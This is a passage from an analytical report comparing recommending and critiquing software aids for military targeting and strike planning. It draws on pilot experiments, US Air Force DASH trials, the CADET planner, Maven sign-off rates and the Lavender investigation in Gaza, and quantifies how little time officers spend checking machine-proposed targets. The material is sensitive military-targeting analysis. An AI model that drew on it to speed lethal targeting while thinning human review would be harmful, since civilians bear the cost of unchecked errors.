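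| Early hints, then recommendations | 119 seconds faster than baseline (p = 0.006) | 82 seconds faster than recommendations only (p = 0.073) | No clear difference |

Researchers usually treat a difference as more than chance only if p is below 0.05. By that standard, the time saved by recommendations was a borderline result in both the engine failure (85 seconds) and the medical emergency (82 seconds).

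### When a recommendation saved time

Recommendations alone helped in one of the three emergencies, an engine failure, which was not the most urgent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how much the pilots had to compare. After the engine failure, pilots examined several airports in detail, and the software made that easier. When a passenger was in danger of dying, most looked only at the nearest airport, which was already at the top of the baseline table because the table listed airports by flying time. Pilots who received a recommendation for the same airport still had to check it.

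One pilot who had used the baseline version predicted that someone who wanted to question the computer, decide for themselves and use everything on offer would "probably need ages to figure it all out".

A recommendation saves the time a person would have spent finding a solution, so it can't save much if a well-ordered display makes the solution easy to find. An officer who needs the closest armed aircraft to attack a launcher that is about to leave may do as well with a list sorted by flying time as with a recommendation. A recommendation is more useful when the officer must also balance blast radius, direction of attack and fuel, but it also takes longer to check.

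The study found no time savings in the medical emergency, but that result is uncertain. With eight pilots per version, two averages had to differ by almost 90 seconds to be statistically significant. The recommending version could have saved 30 seconds without the study detecting it, which would matter for a target that will disappear within three minutes.

Practice may also explain part of the gains after the engine failure. It was the first emergency, and pilots with early hints had already been using the table for a few minutes when the engine failed. The others had received an introduction but had not yet used the table in flight. This difference could have inflated the savings of 99 and 119 seconds. It could not have affected the saving of 85 seconds, because neither the recommending group nor the baseline group had the table beforehand.

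### Planning before the emergency

In the medical emergency, pilots who had early hints and then a recommendation decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots who had only the recommendation. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. The pilots' comments while they worked make the result more credible than the p-value alone would. During the quiet part of the flight, many of those with both forms of support had already settled on Casablanca in case something very urgent happened. When the passenger fell ill, the aid recommended the same airport and they could act on their plan.

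Six of these eight pilots used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind, compared with two of the eight who had only recommendations. Pilots who had only recommendations more often started from the recommended airport and looked for reasons against it.

The combined version comes close to differential critiquing with the planning done early, because the pilot only had to compare two plans once timing started. In the time model, preparing plans in advance reduced the time a critic adds more than any other method did, and this result is the nearest thing to a measurement of that saving. In the Air Force model of an operations centre, 82 seconds is about a sixth of the fastest staff process and about 7% of the average one.

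However, the software had no information about the pilot's plan, so it could not comment on it. The pilot had also made the plan with the software's hints on the screen, so it was less independent than a plan written for a critiquing aid.

Nearly every plan also matched the machine's recommendation. In the end, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the baseline version. The 82 seconds therefore measure the time preparation saves when the recommendation matches the plan. No pilot with a prepared plan received a bad recommendation in an urgent case. In the laboratory experiments, people took longer when the machine's answer contradicted their own.

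In the medical emergency, pilots given early hints without a recommendation were not clearly faster than the baseline, although five of the eight visibly used a plan they had prepared. Prepared pilots may decide faster only when a second opinion confirms their plan, but the groups are too small to rule out chance.

Since the measured times excluded preparation, the combined version may have taken more total work. That hardly matters for a target that will soon disappear, because the extra work is done before the time limit starts, but under a daily quota the preparation time counts too.

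Pilots' prepared plans sometimes no longer fit the situation. After the engine failed, pilots spent several minutes securing it while the aircraft flew on, and then had to reorient themselves before choosing an airport. When Hamburg closed, most had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but now needed a convenient airport near their destination. The tablet aid put a black border around hints that were new since the emergency began, which could help in these cases. A critiquing aid could similarly mark the parts of a prepared strike plan that no longer fit.

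### A plausible airport with a hidden flaw

Zhang and colleagues designed the Hamburg scenario to test overreliance. Hanover is the usual alternative to Hamburg, but other flights bound for Hamburg would divert there too. The scenario was based on a real closure, during which Hanover ran out of room. The scoring formula did not include traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that the software used only the information in the table.

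| | Baseline | Recommendations only | Early hints only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Avoided Hanover only for other reasons | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pilots made more mistakes with recommendations only than in the baseline, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02) even with so few pilots. The scenario involved no time pressure, and the recommendation did not make decisions measurably faster.

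The baseline's single error slightly overstates how well it did, because two pilots avoided Hanover without thinking of traffic, preferring Berlin because it was closer. If only pilots who avoided Hanover because of traffic are counted, the combined version did as well as the baseline, with five pilots each. In the group with recommendations only, both pilots who thought of traffic had first set the recommendations aside to think for themselves.

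This result only weakly supports the argument for letting people plan first. If the recommending and combined versions were equally risky, a gap at least as wide as six errors to three would still appear about one time in six. The plans pilots had made in normal flight did not suit this scenario either, so early planning may not explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues could not tell from the recordings whether the recommendations had influenced the two groups' thinking differently.

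The time model's worked example, in which 20% of the machine's plans were faulty, shows how much a gap of this size could matter. If officers noticed a quarter of the faults, as pilots who got only recommendations did in this one case, 15% of plans would still be faulty when the force acted on them. If they noticed five in eight, as in the combined group, 7.5% would be, slightly below the 9% for critiquing.

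Half of the pilots with early hints chose Hanover, although no software had recommended it. The colours seem to have played a part, because the aid marked the slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports red. Pilots with the baseline version dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them. Many of those who saw the red marks also considered the runways safe, but found the colour hard to ignore. An analytical critic could do the same damage by flagging a harmless detail in a sound strike plan, if the officer then switches to a worse plan that triggers no warning.

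The pilots disagreed about recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Some suggested the aid should show its choice only after the pilot had decided, or point out criteria the pilot might have forgotten, which would make it a critic. One compared waiting for the pilot's decision to good cockpit practice, where the captain avoids naming an airport first because the first officer is then likely just to agree.

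Participants agreed much more about the table, and 30 of the 32 valued its quick overview of information that they otherwise have to collect from several sources. A force could provide an equivalent display with either design, which would save the officer time without proposing a decision. However, the pilots in the study worked alone, whereas airliners normally have two pilots who can question each other. A targeting staff has even more people, so one member might catch a flaw that another missed.

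### Pairing targets and weapons with an unreliable aid

A military experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied how much of the decision the software made. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes it as a "sensor-to-shooter" simulation, meaning it covered the step from detecting an enemy to assigning someone to attack. Participants saw a map with enemy units, friendly battalions and artillery. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it.

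One version of the aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the judgement to the participant. The other versions made recommendations by showing all the pairings in order of priority, the top three, or only the best one. The aid was correct either 80% or 60% of the time.

When the aid was right, all the versions improved accuracy. Recommendations helped more than the plain list, and a single best choice helped most. Reliable recommendations also made decisions significantly faster, although Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo do not say by how many seconds. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the plain list. An earlier air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) also found that bad advice did more harm as a recommendation than as information about a target.

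The most surprising result is that the ranking in the complete ranked list misled people even though they could still see every option, much as with the plain list. Showing an officer more options is therefore a weak protection if the software has already ranked them. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people with a plain list keep judging each option for themselves, so they are less exposed to the software's mistakes.

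Wrong recommendations did more harm when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, probably because people had less reason to doubt it. This does not make the less reliable aid safer overall, because it gives 40 wrong recommendations in a hundred rather than 20. The more reliable aid would lead to more mistakes in total only if people followed its wrong recommendations more than twice as often.

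Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that software can safely do most of the gathering and analysis of information, but should have a more moderate role in choosing what to do. They mention THAAD, a US system for intercepting ballistic missiles, which automates much of the work up to and including deciding what to do, but leaves a human in control of carrying out the decision. Their advice implies that bringing in human control this late is risky unless the software is almost never wrong, though an incoming missile leaves very little time for anything else.

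The plain list preserved people's judgement without making them state a decision first, so it was not a critic. It resembles the hints in the pilots' aid, and it suggests that software that doesn't rank options may provide some of the benefit of planning first. The drawback is slower decisions, since the recommendations sped them up when the aid was reliable.

People don't always comply with a machine, even when time is short. *To Shoot or Not to Shoot* reports an experiment in which participants had 20 seconds for each of 54 decisions about engaging a target. They received directives from a human or a machine and knew the directives might be wrong. The less experienced participants ignored all the directives and engaged as they saw fit. Operators who ignore an aid won't be misled by it, but they also won't save any time. The experiment tested obedience to orders, so it is only a rough guide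 to how officers would treat a proposed plan.

### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight

Older versions of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile could not change course after launch. The Tactical Tomahawk, which was new in the early 2000s, can receive new target coordinates in flight. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* explains that the Navy therefore needed a whole system of human control for a job nobody had done before, so designers had no experienced users to study.

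*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) reports tests of a simulator in which 42 Navy participants monitored missiles on a map and redirected them when orders or circumstances changed. A display called the decision matrix showed which missiles could still change target and what each could do later. Like the pilots' table, it was meant to put the relevant facts in one place.

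Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested the display with 42 university students, who controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles with or without it. They concluded that the matrix was useful but could not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. Cummings, by contrast, found a higher workload and worse results with more missiles. How many fast decisions one operator can handle therefore remains unsettled, even for this task.

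The simulator finding most relevant to critiquing aids came from a side task. To measure how busy participants were, the researchers sent them questions through a chat window, such as when the last missile would reach a certain target. The researchers repeatedly told participants that chat was the least important task, but many answered every question before dealing with an urgent retargeting problem.

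Cummings classed people as fixated on chat if they kept answering for more than ten seconds after a retargeting alert. They scored lower on a measure combining decision time and accuracy (correlation −0.29, p = 0.008). The correlation accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores, and Cummings describes the analysis as exploratory. People who were struggling with the main task may also have turned to the chat because it was easier.

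Still, the result makes it less likely that putting a critic's comments in a separate window would keep them from interrupting people. The chat questions had their own part of the screen, and many participants could not ignore them. A critic's comments may be less disruptive because they would concern the task. Cummings cites experiments by Czerwinski and colleagues in which relevant messages disrupted people less than irrelevant ones. Holding messages back at key moments also helped, which supports delaying a critic's less urgent comments.

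### Ninety seconds to rework a strike plan

Another Tomahawk simulation, the missile-matching task from the experiments on time pressure, shows what can happen when orders change during planning. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues analysed data from 16 participants, most of them MIT students. In one scenario, participants had five minutes to assign missiles to missions. In the other, they started with the same five minutes, but after three and a half minutes a message reversed the priorities, making the least important missions the most important and leaving 90 seconds to rework the plan.

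Participants could assign missiles by hand or ask the software for a complete plan. The software's plans always met the fixed requirements, such as the right warhead and navigation equipment, but were usually not the best available. The change of orders doubled the odds that participants would use the software. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the two scenarios. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to lower performance, or that the software compensated for its effect.

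In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had refused to use the software because they did not know how it worked or believed they could do better. The researchers observed that these people seemed to suffer most when the priorities changed, since they had to start their careful search again. Several others said they should have used the software after the change but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The participant with the best result in the rushed scenario trusted the software to be good enough, called up a plan and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles.

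That participant used a recommending aid well. The software guaranteed that the plan met the fixed requirements, so the participant could concentrate on priorities and improve the plan in the time left. People can check a machine's plan much faster when they know which kinds of fault it can't contain. Software can't offer that guarantee when its recommendation depends on recognising a vehicle in an image.

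The example also shows a limit of planning first, since a single message removed much of the value of three and a half minutes of human planning. If the commander's priorities are likely to change, officers may do better to prepare two or three outline plans than to perfect one. The students had little training, and they did better in whichever scenario came second, so trained strike planners might cope with the change more easily.

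### A critic under a targeting deadline

None of these simulations tests a true critic under a targeting deadline. The pilots' combined aid came closest, but its software did not examine their plans, and they were not choosing targets. Rovira and colleagues compared kinds of assistance without asking people to decide first. In the Tomahawk strike-planning task, participants chose whether to plan by hand or use the software, so the results can't show which order of work is faster. More recent simulator studies with military aircrew have varied the accuracy of an aid's recommendations or tested training for decisions on whether to shoot, but they have not compared operators who first made their own judgement with operators who did not.

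The strike-planning task could support such a test with few changes. Its software already has rules for which missile suits which mission, so it could check a participant's assignments against those rules instead of producing its own. One group would plan with this critic and another would start from the software's plan, and both would face the change of priorities with 90 seconds left. To measure overreliance, researchers would also have to put faults into some of the software's plans, because the original planner never broke a fixed requirement. Trained planners would be better participants than students, since the time a critic adds depends heavily on how quickly its users can plan.

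## Military planning trials

In April 2025 the US Air Force began timing trained personnel against planning software in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to tasks. In Las Vegas, they work through a simulated battle with and without tools that software teams write or adapt during the event. Each of the first three trials covered one part of planning. All the tools the Air Force has described are recommending aids.

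### DASH 1: choosing an action

The task in DASH 1 came before any choice of weapon. Battle managers had to work out which actions, such as striking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one, were possible, permissible and desirable in the simulated battle. In the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) of Air Force public affairs reports that four companies and one Air Force team wrote tools for US and Canadian battle managers.

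The battle managers first played a scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new tools. With the tools, their average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans had alone, and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme, said the machines made about as many errors as people.

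The sevenfold figure describes people working with the software, so it should include the time they spent reading its output, but it doesn't measure how carefully they read. Henley gives no times in minutes and no error rates. The unaided run also came first, as in the investment experiment, so practice may explain part of the gain. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the goal as software that drafts plans and recommends actions but does not order lethal force.

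### DASH 2: matching weapons to targets

In July 2025, seven teams wrote software to find the best available weapon system for destroying an already identified target. One battle manager said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that a strike might need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link. The tools read each incoming task and returned a ranked list of options, often with reasons for the ranking.

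The best-known result comes from Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the trials. He said that human staff made three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools made ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). That is about 5.3 minutes per human plan and 0.8 seconds per machine plan, a 400-fold difference. The difference is 120-fold if a commander needs just one set of options, whether it contains three or ten.

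Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster, a much smaller figure. One battle manager remembered the unaided process taking about 10 minutes. A sixteenth of Claude's 16 minutes would be one minute, which would leave time for a person to look at the output, but Ohlund did not say what his figure included.

The official and unofficial accounts of the software's quality also seem to conflict. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. Days later, Claude told journalists that the software's plans weren't necessarily completely viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky is cloudy.

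Both accounts can be true, because software can be as accurate as people and still produce many faulty plans if people do too. The Air Force has not published the human error rate for DASH 2. Henley also reports that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, so about three plans in a batch of ten would be faulty, which fits Claude's description. According to Henley, changing one algorithm would have raised that share to more than 90%, but this is an estimate, not a trial result.

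Even if people and software make equally many errors, the software's errors may take longer to find. A plan with the wrong sensor for the weather looks complete, and the officer will notice the fault only by comparing the weapon with the forecast. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. A critiquing aid with a rule about infrared sensors and clouds could warn an officer who had made the same mistake. But developers could build that rule into a recommending aid just as easily, and Claude expects later versions to take such factors into account. The choice between the two designs matters more for faults that no rule covers, because only a person's own thinking can catch those.

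Two of the tools also produced too many solutions to check individually. Each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Looking at every solution from one tool for ten seconds would take almost 17 hours. In practice, an officer would look only at the top of the list, so how well the tool ranks the options matters more than how many it produces. In the sensor-to-shooter simulation, a ranked list misled people even though they could see every option on it.

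### DASH 3: complete courses of action

In DASH 3, in autumn 2025, people and software produced complete courses of action. For a bomber, this could mean choosing a route and adding refuelling, intelligence, cyber support and aircraft to suppress air defences. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that US, Canadian and British participants typically took around 19 minutes, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

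The official figures are slightly inconsistent. Henley also quotes Ohlund as saying that the machines were up to 90% faster, but taking 90% off 19 minutes leaves about 1.9 minutes, not less than one. Although the gap is too small to change the overall result, it is about as long as a quick check of a plan.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports Ohlund's reasons for caution about comparing the AI tools with the human planners. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and put the participants under stress. Most participants knew air operations best, and one had only two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to remember figures from about 20 pages of briefing documents, and some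 forgot or confused them under pressure.

The software received the same documents, but the company behind the 97% tool had reorganised every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its program could use. In a real operation, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed. The comparison of 19 minutes with one minute excludes both this work and the time people spent reading the documents.

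The 48% is therefore probably lower than an experienced staff would achieve on a familiar kind of strike. The 97% came from the best of several tools, and the Air Force has not published the others' results. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, but nobody has reported how long it took to improve them.

The trial was also a weak test for the kind of fault Claude had described after DASH 2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. A tool could therefore have scored 97% without having learned to keep infrared weapons away from clouds.

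Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. If all 13 took equally long, making one instant would shorten the process by about 8%. The real steps surely differ in length, and other software may speed up some of them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

### Trials in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in a trial called MASH. One tool proposed actions, another matched weapons or other means to them, and a third added the supporting forces. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a participant, Captain Adam Sochia, as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, but a week later could do five or six in the same time with the software.

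Sochia's estimate comes to roughly ten minutes per task. It is more useful than the eight seconds from DASH 2 for judging an aid that makes recommendations, because it covers a whole task with people involved. If the software still needed only a minute or so, people spent most of the remaining time on other work, which may have included checking. But this is one participant's recollection, and both his team and the software had improved during the week. Developers sat behind the participants and changed the tools in response to their comments.

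Joining tools can also compound their errors. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the chain would be right only 73% of the time. At 97% each, it would be right 91% of the time. The Air Force has not published a validity rate for MASH. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was ongoing and that early trends resembled the earlier results (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

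The Air Force reported another DASH trial in September 2026. A Space Force member led a crew that included Air Force battle managers, in a scenario where even the rules of engagement could change during a run. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software measured the crew's performance with and without the companies' tools and showed participants the results immediately. The organisers therefore had performance data, but Henley gives no times or validity rates. Edwards (2026) mentions workload data in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* but also gives no figures.

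| Trial | People alone | With software | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | No times published | Team decides seven times faster | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | Software alone makes 10 plans in about 8 seconds | On par with people; one tool at 70% |
| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | About 19 minutes | Software alone takes under a minute | People 48%, best tool 97% |
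| MASH, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes per task | Team does 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | No figures published |
| DASH, reported September 2026 | No times published | No times published | No figures published |

### How much checking would use up the gain

None of the DASH accounts says how long people took to check or repair a machine's plan. The break-even formula from the time model can still show how long they could have taken before the software lost its lead. For DASH 2, if people check all ten machine plans for *v* seconds each and nobody checks the human plans, the two methods take equally long when:

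8 + 10v = 960

This gives a *v* of about 95 seconds. However, human plans also need checking, and faulty plans of either kind need repair. The table shows how the limit changes. The two-minute repair time and the 30% fault rate are both assumptions, and the fault rate comes from the tool with 70% validity.

| What people do in DASH 2 | Break-even checking time per plan |
|---|---|
| Check all ten machine plans, but no human plans | 95 seconds |
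| Also repair three faulty machine plans | 59 seconds |
| Check all ten machine plans and all three human plans, without repairs | 136 seconds |
| Check all the plans and repair 30% of each kind | 100 seconds |
| Check only three machine plans, but no human plans | 317 seconds |

If people check three plans of each kind equally thoroughly, checking adds the same time to both sides, so the software keeps its lead of almost 16 minutes however long each check takes.

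A commander usually needs only one good plan, so an officer could go down the machine's list and stop at the first plan that passes a check. In the time model's worked example, an officer notices half the faults in a 90-second check. If 30% of the plans are faulty and the ranking does not favor sound ones, 85% of all plans pass. The officer then needs 1.2 checks on average, and the whole process takes about 1.9 minutes, but 18% of the accepted plans are faulty.

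A critiquing aid would have been slower in DASH 2 but might have left fewer errors. One human plan took about 5.3 minutes. Suppose that 30% of the human plans were also faulty and that a critic performed as in the worked example, finding 70% of the faults. Reading the criticism and revising the plan would raise the time to 6.3 minutes, and 9% of plans would still be faulty.

The officer with the machine's list would have to notice 77% of the faults to reach the same 9%. On the worked example's detection curve, this takes 3.2 minutes per check and 4.3 minutes in total. The recommending aid would then be only about 1.5 times as fast as the critiquing aid, although its software generates plans hundreds of times faster than people do.

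The result is very different if only 10% of the machine's plans are faulty, which is roughly what the algorithm fix was supposed to achieve. A 15-second check would then reach 9%, and the recommending aid would be about 16 times as fast. Reducing the fault rate therefore saves far more time than making the software faster. These comparisons use invented values for the critic and the officer's skill at checking, so they show how sensitive the result is but don't predict what the Air Force would have measured.

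In DASH 3, the best tool had a lead of about 18 minutes, so a single check would have to take about that long to erase it. If the tool returned ten courses of action within the minute and someone checked them all, the limit would be 1.8 minutes each. An officer who checked by planning independently, the method Woods considered plausible, would need about 19 minutes and lose the entire lead.

Checking the human plans as well would increase the software's advantage here, because more than half of them were faulty. A critic would reduce those faults, but only 3% of the best tool's output was faulty before anyone checked it. To match that, a critic would have to find 94% of the faults in the human plans, and officers would have to fix every fault it found. A good recommending aid would be very hard to beat on problems that people haven't trained for, when a developer has prepared the data.

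However, the officers who would check the machine's plans produced valid plans of their own only half the time. Judging a plan may be easier than writing one, but someone who doesn't know what a jammer can do would have trouble noticing that the software has chosen the wrong jammer. If the tool were less accurate in a real operation than in the trial, these officers might not notice.

### An older trial that counted correction

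In the early 2000s, the US Army tested a battle-planning program called CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool) and counted the time needed to correct its plans. CADET planned ground operations rather than air strikes. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd et al., 2016) reports that a user entered a sketch and a short description of an operation, typically with 2 to 20 main tasks. CADET expanded this into as many as 500 detailed actions, assigned units and routes, estimated losses and supplies, and added likely enemy reactions and responses to them. This took about 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

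Kott and colleagues tested CADET on five brigade attacks from past exercises for which Army staffs had written plans by hand. They had no records of how long the staffs had worked, but people who knew similar exercises estimated that four or five officers spent three to four hours on each plan, or about 16 person-hours. CADET produced each plan in less than two minutes, and a retired officer then spent about 20 minutes reviewing and editing it. He changed or deleted at most 2–3% of the entries.

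Nine judges, most of them serving Army or Marine officers, graded the plans without knowing who or what had made them. To prevent bias for or against computers, the researchers made some copies of the staff plans look machine-made and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to some copies of CADET's plans. On a ten-point scale, where 5 meant typical Army quality, CADET's edited plans averaged 4.2 and the staff plans 4.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the undisguised copies, CADET's plans scored slightly higher, at 4.4 against 3.9.

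The judges often disagreed about the same plan, and each reviewed only four plans. With 36 reviews and a standard deviation of about two points, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of one point. Some judges disliked the amount of detail in CADET's plans, apparently because they assumed a human staff had wasted time on it.

Kott and colleagues describe CADET as almost two orders of magnitude faster, but their figures show a 40-fold reduction in person-hours, from 16 to 0.4. Elapsed time matters more to a commander waiting for a plan, and it fell from three or four hours to about 22 minutes with CADET, an 8- to 11-fold speedup. Checking and repair took about nine-tenths of those 22 minutes. Without them, the speedup would have been at least 90-fold.

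Even this check may have been shallow, since 20 minutes allows only four seconds per entry for a plan with 300 entries. The researchers did not plant faults to see whether the reviewer found them, so how much error remained is unknown. They also excluded the time spent entering the sketch and description, reasoning that a modern headquarters would receive them digitally.

An experiment from fiscal year 2000 suggests that other users would have edited more. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes eight officers who planned brigade operations in two teams of four. One day, the first team used a set of tools that included CADET while the other worked by hand, and the next day they swapped. The teams using the software edited 10–15% of the entries in the detailed plan. Observers recorded times, but the paper reports only that the software could save several hours of wargaming.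 It makes no statistical claims because each team used each method only once.

Rasch and colleagues found that the software saved time only when it turned the outline into a detailed schedule. Entering the outline into the computer could take as long as drawing it on a map. Officers also had trouble reading the schedule, a large table showing which unit does what and when, although it followed the usual Army format. The researchers suspect that such a table works well as shorthand for one's own thinking but not for explaining someone else's. A recommending aid will often have this problem, because the officer has to reconstruct the reasons for a plan before checking it, whereas a critiquing aid comments on a plan the officer already understands.

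### Speed with people included

The trials leave little doubt that software can generate military plans far faster than people can. The gains are much smaller when they account for the time people spend working with the software: sevenfold in DASH 1, five- or sixfold in MASH, and 8- to 11-fold in elapsed time for CADET. These figures come from different tasks, and each has weaknesses, but they make it unlikely that a staff would get close to a hundredfold gain in practice. Only the CADET experiment gives a correction time, which combines checking and repair. No one has measured how much of the DASH tools' gain would be lost to correction.

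No trial included a group with a critiquing aid. The software in the experiment that Rasch and colleagues describe was called the Integrated Course of Action Critiquing and Elaboration System, but the paper mentions programs that criticise officers' plans only as a possible later addition. The trials therefore can't show how much time a critiquing aid would add, or how many of the faulty human plans in DASH 3 it would have helped fix. They do suggest how long people need to produce a plan for it to criticise, from about 5 minutes for one plan in DASH 2 to an estimated three or four hours for a brigade attack.

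CADET resembled a critic in one respect, because it highlighted any part of an operation that it found infeasible, for example when a unit could not arrive in time. It still finished the plan. Kott and colleagues found that such problems often pointed to a flaw in the human outline. The user could then change the outline or accept the risk, sometimes for reasons that the program did not take into account.

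A targeting aid could divide the work in the same way. An officer would choose the target, the intended effect and a rough time, and the software would work out the aircraft, munition and fuel and report where the officer's idea fails. Entering three choices would take much less time than writing a full plan, and the officer would still make the most important judgements first. Someone would have to check the details the software filled in, but their purpose would be easier to see.

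## What reports and investigations from war show

The Air Force trials timed people and software but not the checking in between. Reports from recent wars give a few figures for that checking, mostly from officers who spoke to journalists. Investigations of strikes that killed civilians also show how much time staff had and how they used it.

### Eighty sign-offs an hour

The best-known review time for the Maven Smart System comes from Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), a Bloomberg feature about the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. A senior targeting officer estimated that one person could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That works out to 45 seconds per target with Maven and two minutes without it. Both figures come from one officer's estimate, and 80 an hour is the upper end of it.

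The officer's estimate covers only sign-offs. It leaves out the earlier work by other people and the software to find and identify each target and gather intelligence on it, as well as any separate legal or intelligence vetting and any later correction. It also doesn't show how many of the 80 targets were wrong. The 45 seconds were spent on the last check in a series, and could be enough if the earlier checks were good.

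The saving of 75 seconds has two possible explanations. One is that Maven spares the officer from opening several programs and copying coordinates between them, so the officer could be thinking for as long as before. CSIS argues that the system can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour because it gathers the data in one place. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024. The other explanation is that the officer thinks less. Manson's officer described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept.", which suggests that less thinking accounts for at least some of the saving.

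If the lost time was all thinking time, the time model's detection curve gives a rough estimate of the effect. A two-minute check finds about 60% of the faults and a 45-second check about 29%. For the shorter check to leave the same residual error, the targets reaching the officer would have to contain over 40% fewer faults than before. Manson's feature gives some reason to doubt that they did in 2024. Soldiers recognised a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. However, these rates are for recognising objects in images, and a tank that the software overlooks never reaches the officer as a faulty target. Newer models probably do better.

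The volume has grown since. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. She also thinks the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. At 80 targets an hour, signing off 5,000 takes about 63 hours of officers' time, or eight officers working eight-hour shifts. At 30 an hour, it takes about 167 hours, or 21 officers.

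The 5,000 figure is a capacity, and actual strikes have been fewer. In the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) writes that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Spending two minutes instead of 45 seconds on each would have added 21 hours of work, which three more officers could have done in a day. The real burden would be higher because several people have to look at each target and trained officers are scarce, but it still seems small for a force that can hit 1,000 targets in a day.

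### Twenty seconds per name

The shortest well-known review time comes from Gaza. Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. The investigation covered software, also called Lavender, that rated Gaza residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man, and getting through dozens a day.

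This figure covers the decision to treat a suspected junior militant as a target. It excludes the time needed to find the person, choose a munition and estimate how many civilians would die. The officers also told Abraham that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong, based on a manual check of a few hundred names. In the time model's worked example, a 20-second glance caught one fault in ten, which would leave nine of the ten wrong names in every hundred. Checking only the person's sex probably catches fewer, since it can't detect a man wrongly identified because he has the same name as a militant or uses a phone that once belonged to one.

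The Israeli military disputed the account in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definitions. It did not say how long these reviews take. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an examination while some of its officers spend only 20 seconds on it. However, the testimony of six anonymous officers doesn't show how common such short reviews were.

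If the officers are right, the pace was a choice, because a name stays on a list for longer than 20 seconds. According to Abraham's sources, the army usually struck these men at home, after another program reported that they had arrived. That step did have a deadline, and sometimes the bomb fell so long after the report that the man had left and only his family was in the house. Staff could have checked the names days earlier without adding to that delay.

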